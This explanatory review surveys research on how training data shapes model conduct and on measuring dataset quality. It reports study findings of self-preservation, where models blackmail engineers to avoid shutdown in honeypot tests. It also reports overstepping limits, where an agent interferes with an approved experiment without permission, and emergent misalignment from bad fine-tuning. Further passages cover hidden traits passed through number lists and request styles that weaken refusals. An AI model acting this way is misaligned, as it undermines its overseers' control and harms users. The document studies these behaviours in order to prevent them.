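A model trained to give advice may later have to act, because developers increasingly use language models as agents that read emails, edit files and run programs with little supervision. No dataset can include every situation in which doing harm would help an agent reach its goal, so the agent's conduct in situations the dataset leaves out depends on how it generalises from other examples.

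In 2025, Anthropic found that its model Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs in fictional tests, for instance to prevent engineers from shutting it down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace the problem mainly to poor prompt coverage, since most of the training meant to make Claude 4 behave well consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. They suggest that in an unfamiliar setting the model falls back on its pretraining and treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story about an AI. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

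### Matching the test or advising someone else

Kutasov and colleagues used three sets of honeypots to test training data for Claude Sonnet 4. Honeypots are scenarios that give the model a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, in this case blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The model took the unethical option 22% of the time on average.

The team first tried data that closely matched the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios, and they kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model had resisted the temptation. This method, rejection sampling, gave close prompt coverage, good model fit and the right action in every example. Misconduct fell only to 15%. One possible reason is that a model that already resists 78% of the time learns little from more examples of itself resisting.

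They then sampled new responses with added instructions, such as opposing deception and leaving final decisions to humans, and removed these instructions before training. The assistant resisted in both sets, but in the new one it more often explained its ethical reasons. In one example, it said that changing performance data would be falsification and planned to object through proper channels. Training on the best version of this data cut misconduct to about 3%.

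In the third dataset, "difficult advice", a user faced a dilemma and asked the assistant for advice. There were no honeypots for the assistant. In one conversation, a security architect for an electricity grid wants to let automatic defences act more often without human approval. The assistant declines to choose a threshold, asks why an earlier automatic response caused a power cut, and suggests letting only easily reversible measures run unsupervised.

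| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Matching honeypots, filtered for good behaviour | about 30 million | 15% |
| Matching honeypots, with ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same kind of data, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice, without the final rewriting | – | 19% |

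Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, gives the same 22%, 15% and 3%. Both accounts describe the advice data as 28 times as efficient, which fits a comparison with the 85-million-token set. Compared with the smaller set with ethical reasoning, the advice data achieved a better result with about a tenth as many tokens. The longer account's introduction says the advice data reduced misconduct to zero, but later figures in that account imply about 1%.

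The last row of the table shows how much the quality of the responses mattered. To make the advice data, Claude wrote a scenario based on a section of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. It then revised the prompt, drafted a response, and rewrote the response while referring to that section. Misconduct was 2% without the prompt revision, within the margin of error of the full version, but 19% without the final rewrite, hardly better than with no training.

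Training data gained no advantage just from being unlike the test, and the advice data worked only when its responses were very good. Claude wrote all the responses, so model fit probably doesn't explain the differences. But the rewriting also brought in more of the constitution's content, so its effect may not have come only from better answers.

The model trained on the advice data had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of failures than the honeypots. Training on the matching honeypots had not improved conduct on that assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very unlike the honeypots.

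Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the original test, but this doesn't establish how they behave in other situations. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in scenarios including one where an agent at an AI company objects to an experiment its team has approved. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered without permission in 13 of 20 runs and Opus 4.7 in 2 of 20, though both told the team what they had done. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce failures, so these rates are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use.

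### Documents and stories about good conduct

Kutasov and colleagues also tried data that contains no example responses. They trained base models on machine-written blog posts, papers and podcast transcripts about Claude's constitution, and then on ordinary chats. With a large set of these documents and many stories about well-behaved AIs, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. These figures cover only blackmail and can't be compared with those in the table.

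Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, and they were not specifically about blackmail. Adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many showed a character setting boundaries or handling self-criticism, but Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure this was necessary. They think any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked.

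The improvement also lasted through reinforcement learning. The team gave four versions of a smaller Claude model the same further training, and the versions that started out better behaved kept their lead. However, this training rewarded harmless behaviour, so the experiment did not test whether good conduct survives rewards for something else. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

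OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a harder test. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and instruction tuning, and alignment midtraining uses that stage to teach a model about good conduct. OpenAI trained one copy of a model similar to its o4-mini on 340 million tokens of text about AIs that choose the right action, and another copy on the same amount of text about AIs that choose the wrong one. It then trained both copies with supervised tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks such as maths and coding, but gave them no safety training.

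The first copy did better on multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents. The two copies did not differ consistently in realistic chats, and on agent tasks neither differed on average from a copy that was not trained on the documents. On one chat benchmark, the copy trained on bad conduct behaved better than the first, which OpenAI can't explain.

The documents came from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reports that the benefits of such text persisted through supervised tuning and DPO. Anthropic's more hopeful results may be due to its documents, which describe Claude itself and explain its values, or to the later training, which rewarded good conduct. The experiments differ in both respects, so they can't show which matters more.

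### Why the same examples can teach different values

A single example of good conduct is consistent with many rules. An agent that refuses to sabotage a rival could be following a general rule against deception or only a rule against sabotaging rivals. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested whether earlier training can determine which rule a model learns.

Researchers gave two copies of Llama-3.1-8B different documents about the same preferences in cheese. One set attributed the preferences to a belief in affordable goods, the other to a fondness for American culture. The researchers then trained both copies on identical chats in which the assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards, the first copy favoured affordable art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American political positions.

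Bayes' rule gives a simple picture of how this could work. Let $A$ and $B$ be two values the model might learn, and $D$ the demonstrations:

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

If both values predict the same cheese preferences, the first factor on the right is 1, so the demonstrations don't change the balance between the two values that earlier training set. A neural network's inductive bias can have a similar effect, although the network doesn't carry out this calculation.

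Li and colleagues then trained models on documents about self-preservation, which explained, for instance, how fear of termination can distort judgement. They followed these with simple conversations, then tested the models as email agents that discover they may be replaced. Misconduct fell from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Training on conversations with written reasoning, but without the documents, reduced misconduct only to 48% and 14%, respectively. With enough of these conversations, though, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents as with them.

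This could explain why reasons mattered so much in the honeypot data. A bare refusal could reflect a habit of avoiding one kind of trap, while a refusal that includes reasons why deception is wrong fits a broader rule much better. Detailed subrules can also narrow the possibilities. When Li and colleagues started from a list of five rules, adding either explanations or detailed subrules reduced misconduct, but explanations did more to stop models from twisting the rules to justify harm. For Qwen2.5, the rate of such reasoning fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with subrules.

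The effect of the documents is less reliable than the cheese example suggests. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) repeated that experiment as closely as they could on six models. They tested whether the documents and chats together had an effect beyond what either produced alone. Of twelve comparisons, six showed a clear effect, one a marginal effect and five none.

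Another experiment used an invented world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships. One set of documents described AIs that follow a charter with fair rules for sharing out work, and another described AIs that choose the cheapest crew. GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, was trained on 190 million tokens about the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the crew required by the charter was also the cheapest. In later cases where the two differed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 2% of the examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew reduced this to 13%.

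The first factor in Bayes' rule was no longer 1. If each of those 164 examples were twice as likely under the profit rule, together they would favour it by $2^{164}$ to 1, or about $10^{49}$ to 1. Earlier training can decide between two explanations that fit the data equally well, but it is unlikely to outweigh examples that contradict one of them. Bayes' rule is only an approximate description here, because a strict calculation would leave almost no trace of the charter.

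The change did not show in the model's conversation. The model knew and endorsed the charter about as much as before, so asking a model about its values may not reveal how it will act.

Documents were also a weak substitute for examples of each rule. In another experiment, documents covered all seven of the charter's clauses, but the examples required only five. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% without the documents. In an invented programming language, training on examples of four rules made the models less likely to use four others they had learned from documents.

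Even so, documents can reduce the effect of bad examples. When Baines and colleagues repeated the email-agent experiment with Qwen2.5-32B, adding 2% contrary examples raised the misconduct rate from 6% to 31%. Without the documents, the rate was 65%.

### Bad examples that spread

Training on harmful examples in one subject can also change a model's behavior in unrelated ones. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the rate of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions but 6% on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training prompts presented the same kind of code as material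 for a security course.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with bad advice. They had GPT-4o write correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and maths. Training on wrong answers in any subject made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. After training on bad car advice, it suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

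This is a reason for caution about training on flawed reasoning traces. The experiments in which student models learned maths from wrong traces measured accuracy, so they could have missed a change in conduct. But the teacher models in those experiments were mostly trying to solve the problems, whereas GPT-4o gave wrong answers on request. Wang and colleagues also tested flawed answers written by people, and these produced broad misalignment only when the tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Ordinary mistakes may therefore be less dangerous than deliberate ones.

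Wang and colleagues also examined GPT-4o's activations with a sparse autoencoder, which splits them into features that people can often interpret. They called one feature the "toxic persona" because it was most active on text by morally questionable or abusive characters. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it suppressed misconduct in the tuned models. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also led to broad misalignment, even though a reward contains far less information than a written response. Both results suggest that the model could already play such a character and that training made it more likely to do so. Training on about 200 good examples was enough to suppress the misconduct caused by insecure code.

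Good conduct can spread in a similar way. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded a model for traits such as honesty and openness to correction. It did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks than a model given the same amount of other training. Even when the conversations used to teach these traits were only about health, the model became less deceptive and less likely to cheat on tasks outside health.

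### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Bad advice can at least be found by reading it. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, the training data contains nothing objectionable. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. A developer instructs a teacher model to love cats, then has it continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
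2. A filter removes any response that contains something other than numbers.
3. A student trains on the remaining lists without seeing the instruction about cats.
4. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than before.

Checking the quality of the data can't prevent this, because every list is a good answer to its prompt. The trait depends on small differences in which numbers the teacher chooses. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites earlier work that found most of the effect comes from a few "divergence tokens", where teachers with different traits would make different predictions. Excluding these tokens from training mostly removed the effect.

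The effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same base model. Presumably the love of cats shifts the teacher's number choices in a way specific to that model, and a student with nearly the same parameters can reproduce those choices by making a similar internal change. If so, training on text from a closely related model has a hidden drawback, even though such text usually fits the student well. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can also pass between different models when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects. The student also doesn't always pick up the same trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a teacher's favourite colour sometimes raised the student's preference for a different colour more than for the teacher's favourite.

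Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile in openly available models. They used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, whose number depends on a setting called the rank. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers at rank 32 but only 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the model's parameters.

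The effect also depended on context. The student had trained with Qwen's standard opening instruction, which includes the model's name. Without that instruction in the test, the rank-32 student mentioned wolves only 12.9% of the time. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a by-product of LoRA settings and context. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models. The conclusion may not hold for those models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its tuning service trains them.

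### How a familiar style weakens refusals

A harmless response format can also affect conduct. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) removed the wording that asked for a particular style, such as "create a list of", from 2,134 harmful requests. Of 36 models, 32 complied more often with the full requests than with the shortened versions. This comparison is hard to interpret because a shortened version may not read as a request at all.

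In one experiment, researchers tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already learned to refuse harmful requests, on 1,000 harmless examples. In some versions of the data every prompt asked for a list, and in others every prompt asked for a poem. The model then complied much more often with harmful requests in the style used in its tuning data. Mixing in examples without that style reduced the effect, but moving the style wording from the start of the prompt to the end made little difference.

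The likely reason is that the model learned to treat a request for a list as a sign of a harmless task. Adding a few safety examples in the same style restored its refusals and worked better than adding them in other styles. A developer who tunes a model to write recipes as lists should therefore include some harmful requests for lists, paired with refusals.

### What keeps a narrow lesson narrow

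Nadaf distinguishes two explanations of why training on a narrow task changes a model's other behaviour. The first is that training data is evidence about its author, so a model that learns to write bad medical advice comes to imitate a reckless author, who would also be reckless about money. The second is that learning the narrow task happens to change parameters that other behaviour also uses.

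The security-course experiment supports the first explanation, because the code was much the same and only its apparent purpose changed. Subliminal learning seems to fit the second better, since a reader could learn nothing about cats from the numbers. Both processes may occur.

On the first explanation, a model generalises less from a behaviour when the context explains it. A security teacher's request is a good reason to write insecure code, so the code is no evidence of bad character. Conversely, good behaviour should generalise more when the context doesn't explain it, and a result from Kutasov and colleagues is consistent with this. When they placed an instruction to stop at nothing before well-behaved responses during training, misconduct fell further. The instruction couldn't explain the good behaviour, so the model had more reason to treat that behaviour as part of its own character.

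Nadaf tested the first explanation on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before any harmful tuning, the model's activations distinguished a reckless speaker from a careful one in much the same way across four subjects. Blocking this pattern during harmful tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size had no effect. Adding the pattern to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

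However, blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the experiment didn't separate the narrow lesson from the broad one. Nadaf also failed to reproduce the security-course result in the model's answers. Models tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those tuned on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. The expected difference appeared only in a more sensitive measure of how the first training step changed the probabilities of good and bad answers.

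It is still hard to predict from a dataset how much it will change a model's conduct in other situations. Six thousand examples of bad advice about cars changed GPT-4o's conduct in general, while 10,000 examples of resisting temptation hardly changed Claude's, even in nearly identical situations. The bad advice was probably much further from what the model would already have written, which would have led to larger updates, but the experiments also used different models and tests. The starting model matters as well. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations on a test question before harmful tuning could help predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards.

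## How the value of a dataset is measured

A developer can measure a dataset's value by training a model on it and testing the model, as Xie recommends. But the test score also depends on the base model, the training settings and the choice of test, so a careless comparison can rank the worse dataset higher. Because full training runs are expensive, researchers have looked for metrics that predict the test score from the dataset's text alone.

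### Comparing datasets fairly

Both models in a comparison should start from the same base model and train on the same amount of data, measured in either examples or tokens. LIMA and the top-scored Alpaca set each have 1,000 examples, but LIMA's responses contain about eight times as many tokens. Matching the number of examples suits a developer who pays people for each answer, while matching tokens is better if computing is the main cost.

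Training settings can decide which of two datasets appears better. In *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data*, Moon, Seo and Lim (2025) trained Llama-2-7B separately on LIMA and on Alpaca's 1,000 longest examples. They tried 16 combinations of learning rate, learning-rate schedule, batch size and number of passes through the data, and used GPT-4o to compare the models' answers on three sets of prompts. They list five combinations that would have supported the conclusion that the Alpaca examples were better and two that would have favoured LIMA. Of two models trained on LIMA with different combinations, one beat the other by 146 wins to 27 on a set of 180 prompts.

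Identical training settings may happen to suit one dataset better than another, so Moon and colleagues recommend finding the best settings for each dataset and comparing those results. By this standard, the Alpaca examples arguably gave the best results, as Zhao and colleagues had reported. The best settings for Llama-2-7B used 15 passes through the data, while most earlier studies had used three, so many published results may come from undertrained models.

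Chance also affects the result, so each dataset needs several runs, but repeated runs don't make up for a small test. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. *Hint Tuning* reports a drop on this test after filtering, equivalent to two problems.

A selected dataset should also have to beat a random selection of the same size. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) reports that many selection methods do worse than random choice when they pick large sets from large pools. Published instruction-tuning sets often have 300,000 examples or more, far more than most selection experiments use. *Chasing Random* (2024) notes that selecting examples can take considerable compute compared with training on everything, and that selected data may look better than the full dataset partly because nobody tuned the settings for the full dataset.

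One average score can hide what a dataset is good for. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing It in Post*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on three large public datasets with the same settings:

| Test | Base model | Tulu 3 | SmolTalk | Orca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Open LLM Leaderboard (6 tests) | 58.98 | 62.63 | 65.19 | 60.03 |
| Second Open LLM Leaderboard (6 tests) | 27.84 | 37.47 | 38.24 | 36.05 |
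| HumanEval (coding) | 34.76 | 58.54 | 54.51 | 51.37 |
| HumanEval+ (coding) | 28.66 | 45.37 | 44.27 | 40.29 |
| Average of all 14 | 41.74 | 50.32 | 51.38 | 47.72 |

SmolTalk has the best average across the 14 tests, but Tulu 3 is better for coding, which only two of the tests cover. The leaderboards also miss part of what SmolTalk offers because they don't test long conversations. About 70% of its examples are conversations with several turns, compared with 5% of Tulu 3's.

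### How style fooled the raters

In 2023 many developers hoped to match ChatGPT cheaply by training open models on its answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this with models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and up to 150 million tokens of training text, mostly from conversations that users had posted online. In a blind comparison on 255 prompts, about 70 crowd workers rated roughly 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

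Factual tests gave a very different result. On Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20% before this training and 15% after it, while ChatGPT scored 31%. The imitators also did not improve at coding or on MMLU, a knowledge test.

The models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned model also did so 13% of the time and the tuned model 81%, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. When asked how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, a simpler form of reinforcement learning, a tuned model wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, much as ChatGPT had, but the content was completely wrong. Crowd workers without expert knowledge could easily miss such errors, and GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as theirs.

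Prompt coverage explains part of the failure. Gudibande and colleagues also trained the model on 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers, which raised its Natural Questions score from 20% to 27%. But Natural Questions only accepts an exact match with a short reference answer, so a model that has learned to write paragraphs can lose points even when its response contains the right answer. Some of the fall after training on conversations, and some of the gain after training on short answers, may therefore be due to the format of the model's answers.

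Developers now usually report chat ratings alongside tests of maths, coding and explicit constraints that a program can check, as the Olmo 3 team did. Language-model judges have also become much better at recognising correct answers. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on JudgeBench, whose labels depend on objective correctness. GPT-4o, released in 2024, agreed with the labels 67% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both from early 2026, agreed 96%.

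### What judges still favour

A judge may prefer an answer because it is longer. Dubois and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, introduced the length-corrected win rate that AlpacaEval 2 uses. As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, the correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's preferences. In simplified form:

$$P(\text{model preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a + b\Delta + c_q)}}$$

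Here $a$ measures how good the model is, $\Delta$ is how much longer its answer is than the opponent's, $b$ is the effect of length, and $c_q$ adjusts for the prompt. The corrected win rate is the average prediction with $\Delta$ set to zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $a=-0.2$, $b=0.8$, $\Delta=1$ and $c_q=0$. The model then wins 65% of comparisons, but its corrected win rate is 45%, so its lead came entirely from length.

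Correcting AlpacaEval scores for answer length raised their rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's votes, from 0.93 to 0.98. The correction works less well for a model that always writes long answers. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that estimating the effect of length requires both long and short answers from the same model, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check that it has both.

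Formatting can affect a judge's choice more than length does. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with markdown formatting such as headings and lists. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chooses markdown minus the share in which it chooses prose. It was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.10 for GPT-4o. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Training on a dataset full of formatted lists could therefore raise a model's win rate without making its answers better.

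How much judges favour longer answers depends on how researchers measure it. Soumik padded answers to about 2.8 times their length without adding content. Llama 3.3 70B favoured the padded answers (+0.44), while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the short ones (−0.12). Norman and colleagues instead measured the correlation between length and verdict on ordinary pairs of answers, and found it below 0.011 for all 21 judges, including Llama 3.3 70B. A judge that shows little length bias on ordinary answers may therefore still favour padded ones.

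High agreement with people can also give too much confidence in a judge, because two raters agree some of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases in which the two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share in which luck alone would make them agree. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on 84.9% of MT-Bench comparisons but had a kappa of only 0.51. Correcting for chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since kappa would be 0.70 if there were two equally common verdicts. The agreement figure leaves out comparisons that people judged a tie, while the kappa seems to include them. Rankings of judges also vary between tests, with Llama 3.3 70B coming fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench.

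A partial remedy is to ask the judge twice, with the answers in opposite order, and count a changed verdict as a tie. Soumik combined this with a scoring guide and step-by-step reasoning, which raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people by 11.5 percentage points. Swapping the order can't remove a preference for markdown, so a developer would have to put both answers in the same format before the comparison.

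### Familiar tests and lucky checkpoints

A model can score well on a benchmark because its training data included the test questions. In an experiment from *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks after training on 15,000 clean examples, and 53.3% after training on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of the benchmarks. On one maths test, the contaminated model beat a model trained on 1.2 million clean examples.

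Test questions in pretraining data are harder to find. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes models pretrained with up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. Their advantage on the test disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so the models had memorised solutions rather than improved at maths. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports that the effect of contamination grows with the number of repetitions and fades during further training, but was still detectable for questions repeated 144 times.

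Contamination can distort a comparison even when both models start from the same base model, because one dataset may be better at prompting the model to recall memorised answers. Qwen models had improved on MATH-500, a selection from the MATH test, even when reinforcement learning used rewards unrelated to correctness. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes these gains to memorised problems and reports that only accurate rewards brought consistent improvement on a clean benchmark. Many comparisons of reasoning data use Qwen models and MATH, so tests written after the base model's release are safer.

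The scoring program needs checking too. The researchers who ran the experiment with copies of MATH found a bug in a widely used evaluation toolkit that gave the benchmark's own reference solutions a score of only about 70%.

Choosing the best checkpoint by its test score also inflates the result, as it did for some of the wrong traces that Chandra and colleagues tested. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 20% at each of ten checkpoints, and each checkpoint is tested on a different set of 500 questions. The highest of the ten scores would average about 23% by chance alone. Using the same questions for every checkpoint reduces the inflation because the errors are more alike, but doesn't remove it. A developer should choose checkpoints and settings on a separate validation set and use the test set once.

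### Scores computed before training

Perplexity under the base model is among the simplest predictors. For a response $r$ of $T$ tokens to a prompt $q$,

$$\text{PPL}(r \mid q) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(r_k \mid q, r_{<k})\right)$$

A developer can use perplexity to compare datasets before paying for a training run. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025) trained 1,070 models from 12 base models and ten datasets. For many models and tests, datasets with lower perplexity led to larger gains. Perplexity predicted gains better than response length or topic similarity between the training data and the test. LIMA brought no clear advantage over 1,000 random examples from Alpaca or UltraChat.

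This is evidence that model fit matters, but the ten datasets also differed in subject, format and quality. Low perplexity can also indicate dull text. In a small set of examples from *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a text made of repetitions and one with very simple wording had the lowest perplexities, while a well-formed sentence that used "carrot" in an unusual way had the highest.

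Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) measures how much the prompt helps the model predict the response:

$$\text{IFD}(r \mid q) = \frac{\text{PPL}(r \mid q)}{\text{PPL}(r)}$$

A response's instruction-following difficulty (IFD) is its perplexity given the prompt divided by its perplexity alone. If a recipe has a perplexity of 8 alone and 4 after the request for it, its IFD is 0.5. Developers use the score to shrink large datasets, keeping the highest-scoring examples on the theory that a model has the most to learn where the prompt helps least. Han and Huang (2026) tested this in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, using Alpaca's prompts with GPT-4's answers. Llama-3.1-8B trained on the top 10% of examples beat the same model trained on all of them. The share of evaluation prompts it won was about 20 percentage points higher than the share it lost.

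A high IFD can also indicate a problem with the example. A stock reply that would suit any prompt has an IFD near 1, and a value above 1 means that the prompt makes the response less likely, perhaps because the response doesn't match the prompt.

Han and Huang therefore proposed in-context influence, which measures whether an example helps with other tasks. They put a candidate example $a$ in front of a related prompt $q_b$ and calculate how far the difficulty of its response $r_b$ falls:

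$$\text{ICI}_{a \to b} = \text{IFD}(r_b \mid q_b) - \text{IFD}(r_b \mid a, q_b)$$

If a candidate lowers a prompt's difficulty from 0.8 to 0.6, its influence on that prompt is 0.2. The score is the average influence over several varied and difficult prompts, with more weight on those least like the candidate. It is meant for choosing a small training set that generalizes to other prompts. Selecting by this score gave better data than selecting by IFD in three of four comparisons, but the differences were small.

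Difficulty and influence are different measures. The paper reports weak positive correlations between them, of 0.39 and 0.26, although its summary calls the correlation negative. On the Alpaca prompts, the top tenth by difficulty and the top tenth by influence shared 10.1% of their examples, about what two unrelated rankings would share.

Response ratio is simpler still. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, define it as

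$$\text{response ratio} = \frac{\text{tokens in the response}}{\text{tokens in the prompt}}$$

They sorted examples from Natural Instructions and FLAN by this ratio and by three other measures, then divided each ranking into three parts with equal numbers of tokens. They trained two base models on each part. Training on the examples with the highest response ratios most reliably led to low perplexity on unseen examples. Another measure was how closely the response matches the prompt in meaning. Removing the examples with the highest response ratios changed the results for that measure much more than removing the closest matches changed the results for response ratio.

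Most of this advantage may come from having more answer text to train on. In FLAN, the typical high-ratio example had a 44-token prompt and a response of about 25 tokens, while the typical other example had a 114-token prompt and a 3-token response. Models are usually trained only on the response, so with equal total tokens, the high-ratio group had many more tokens to learn from. The judge's scores also overlapped heavily, and each experiment was run only once. The ratio is useful for finding one-word labels in old collections, but not for telling a good long answer from a bad one.

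A short trial run can provide information that a dataset's text doesn't. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) predicts MMLU accuracy from 14 properties of a dataset and ten measurements from the first 100 training steps. On 370 held-out runs, 95.1% of its predictions were within three percentage points of the actual score. The method needs results from many earlier runs, and errors of that size could still reverse a close comparison between two datasets.

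### The rank-surprisal ratio

Choosing a teacher by its own test score is unreliable. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, had 11 reasoning models write traces for the same 5,000 maths problems and trained five base models on each set. The table shows accuracy averaged over four maths tests and three sets of traces per teacher.

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-3B |
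|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (671B) | 91.1 | 77.1 | 28.1 | 47.8 | 55.8 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 91.2 | 71.8 | 22.0 | 45.0 | 53.4 | 26.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 66.7 | 15.2 | 40.7 | 47.9 | 22.9 |
| Nemotron-Super (49B) | 82.3 | 72.2 | 23.7 | 48.3 | 56.4 | 33.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 77.4 | 27.1 | 52.0 | 61.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 92.3 | 77.2 | 26.7 | 50.0 | 58.8 | 31.2 |
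| Magistral-Small (24B) | 71.0 | 68.8 | 22.8 | 47.6 | 52.2 | 30.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 83.4 | 69.5 | 17.9 | 42.7 | 48.4 | 24.4 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus (14B) | 72.7 | 54.1 | 14.5 | 35.2 | 40.2 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.5 | 74.6 | 26.5 | 52.0 | 61.2 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 76.8 | 28.2 | 51.8 | 61.9 | 33.3 |

Qwen3-30B-Thinking scored higher than the other teachers, but it was not the best teacher for any student. Every student did better with Qwen3-4B-Thinking as its teacher than with Qwen3-235B-Thinking.

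Yang and colleagues suggest that a useful trace should surprise the student without being foreign to it. They measure how foreign a token is by its rank among all the tokens the student could have written next:

$$\text{rank}(r_k) = 1 + \text{number of tokens with a higher probability than } r_k$$

A token can have a low probability and still rank near the top, if the student is unsure and spreads its probability over many choices. The rank-surprisal ratio (RSR) of a trace compares the two properties:

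$$\text{RSR}(r) = \frac{\sum_k \min(\text{rank}(r_k),\,100)}{\sum_k -\log p_\theta(r_k \mid q, r_{<k})}$$

A lower score is better. Capping each token's rank at 100 stops a few very unusual tokens from dominating the total. In one trace by GPT-OSS-20B, for instance, Qwen2.5-7B ranked the word "trick" 1,414th.

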